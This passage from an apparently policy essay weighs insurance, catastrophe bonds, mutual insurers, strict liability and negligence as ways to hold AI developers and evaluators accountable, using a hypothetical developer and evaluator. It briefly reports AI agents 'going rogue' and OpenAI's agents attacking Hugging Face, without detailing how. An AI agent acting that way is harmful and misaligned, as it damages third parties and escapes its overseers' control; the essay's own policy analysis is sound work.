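AI insurers might do more to improve oversight than directors' insurers have done, because they would have only a few very large customers and one bad policy could ruin them. This is a guess, and an insurer worried about that risk could refuse to sell the policy.

### Can insurers price a catastrophe that has never happened?

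AIG, Great American and WR Berkley are among the insurers that have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion of cover to each of five developers, and isn't sure whether the annual chance of a full loss is one in 1,000 or one in 50. Ignoring expenses, the right premium per developer is $1 million in the first case and $20 million in the second. Five years without a claim from any of the five would do little to settle which is right, because the chance of that is about 98% if the risk is low and still 60% if it is high.

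Insurers had a similar problem with cyberattacks. As another Institute for Law & AI post explains, companies mostly didn't have to report attacks and often kept them quiet, so insurers couldn't tell how common or costly the attacks were. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to develop. AI insurers may get data sooner. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose known incidents of AI agents going rogue. Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, though nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe.

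Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests copying an exercise in which the federal government makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would help insurers estimate the cost of, say, an AI attack on a power grid, but it would be much less help in estimating the likelihood of one.

Catastrophe bonds would let investors set the price of a developer's catastrophe risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but may lose the money if a defined catastrophe happens. This guarantees that money is available after such a catastrophe, up to the size of the bond. But investors don't know the odds any better than insurers do, and someone would still have to inspect the developer.

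Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, would have the frontier developers jointly own an insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. The members understand the technology better than any outside insurer, and each would lose money if a rival was careless. They might also agree to go easy on one another. (Trout works for an AI insurer, so he has an interest in the subject.)

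A premium doesn't have to be accurate to improve behavior. If the insurer takes $5 million off the premium for an independent test run without safeguards, and the test costs $1 million, Larkfield will pay for the test even if the total premium is wrong by a factor of ten. Insurers could therefore be poor judges of whether catastrophic risk is "very low" and still get developers to take known precautions.

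Insurance stops working for the worst outcomes. An insurer with a $1 billion limit loses the same amount in a $2 billion disaster as in a $200 billion one. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that no plausible policy would cover an accident that killed a million people. At $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion. Trout (2024) would replace private insurers with a mandatory government program that charged developers according to their risk, but he concedes that governments are judgment-proof too when the risk is human extinction. Officials would also have as much trouble setting the price as insurers do.

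### Strict liability for developers alone

The simplest alternative to gatekeeper liability is to make developers alone pay for the harm their models cause, however careful they were. Trout wants developers to be "strictly and exclusively liable" because they can prevent the harm most cheaply. Weil argues against a negligence rule in the magazine Noema. Under that rule, a victim has to identify a well-established precaution that the developer skipped and prove that it would have prevented the harm, but few precautions in AI are well established.

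The idea gained support after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that the law should treat advanced AI like other activities whose risks nobody can fully remove. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

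American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but note that courts rarely add to the list and usually don't apply the rule to products once the maker has sold them. The exception for sold products wouldn't have helped OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because the models were experimental and running on its own systems.

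Strict liability would also make it safer for developers to investigate, because Larkfield would pay for the attack whether or not a memo showed that it knew of the danger. Punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct, would restore some of the incentive not to investigate.

But a developer that wants to know the truth doesn't necessarily want to publish it. If Larkfield's false card wins customers and nobody gets hurt, strict liability for harm costs Larkfield nothing. Oster would owe nothing in either case. This rule would therefore have to be combined with a ban on false statements, like the one in California.

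Even the largest developers would be judgment-proof after a big enough catastrophe. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. Suppose one $1 trillion catastrophe occurs for every 100 minor accidents of the same kind. Adding $10 billion to the damages for each minor accident would make the developer pay for the catastrophe in advance, in amounts that the largest developers could afford. Estimating that ratio is as hard as setting an insurance premium, and a jury would have to do it after hearing from experts on both sides.

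Some supporters of liability don't want it to replace regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) complains that some people on the political right are now using liability as an argument against any regulation. Kahn mentions two other possible drawbacks: strict liability could discourage developers from releasing open-source models and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

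### What Oster would write under three rules

Before the card came out, Oster had two days of access, with the safeguards on, and no in-house results. The table shows what it might sensibly have written at that point if the law had made it liable for its own statement. For strict liability, Oster is assumed to be able to pay whatever it owed.

| Rule | Oster's statement | Its reason to ask for more access |
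|---|---|---|
| Liability for knowing falsehood, including misleading omissions | "In two days, with safeguards on, we found no sign that Larkfield-3 is above the threshold." | Little |
| Negligence, with damages capped at $5 million | "Two days with safeguards on is too little for us to say whether Larkfield-3 is below the threshold." | A careful test would let it give an opinion safely |
| Strict liability | "We ran the tests listed below. We give no opinion on the threshold." | Little, unless it wants to give an opinion |

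The ban on knowing falsehood already does some good. Oster knew the limits of its work, so it couldn't approve a sentence that hid them. But Oster has no legal reason to test for longer, and it has some reason not to ask for Larkfield's in-house results, because it would have to mention any worrying result it saw.

Under a negligence rule, Oster can't safely endorse the threshold claim after two days of access, because a court might find that careless. Larkfield can get the endorsement only by offering more access. With three weeks and the safeguards off, Oster would probably have found what the government laboratory found six months later.

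Negligence can also make extra testing worth more to Oster than strict liability does. In the earlier example, one claim in ten was false, and a $200,000 round of testing caught half of the false ones. Suppose a false claim has a 25% chance of being exposed, which could cost Oster $10 million in reputation and $5 million in damages. Under strict liability, the extra round saves Oster about $188,000 per claim on average, less than the test costs. Under negligence, it saves $250,000, because a careful Oster owes no damages for the false claims it still misses. This assumes that courts can recognize careful work, which jurors may fail to do when they have just heard about an attack.

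Strict liability makes an honest opinion expensive even after careful testing. If there is still a 5% chance that the claim is false and a 25% chance that a false claim is exposed, a $100 million award adds $1.25 million to the expected cost of giving an opinion. An evaluator that could pay the award would probably list its results without giving an opinion. Oster, with only $5 million, would expect to pay $62,500 in damages and might give the opinion anyway.

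Under all three rules, Larkfield could simply leave out a statement it disliked, unless the law required it to publish what Oster wrote.

A legislature could also apply different liability rules to different sentences. Oster controls facts such as how many days it tested and which version, so strict liability for those would cost a careful evaluator very little. A negligence standard with capped liability could cover its opinion on the threshold. Sentences like "we tried hard to get the model to show dangerous abilities" would be harder to classify, because they partly record the work and partly judge how good it was.
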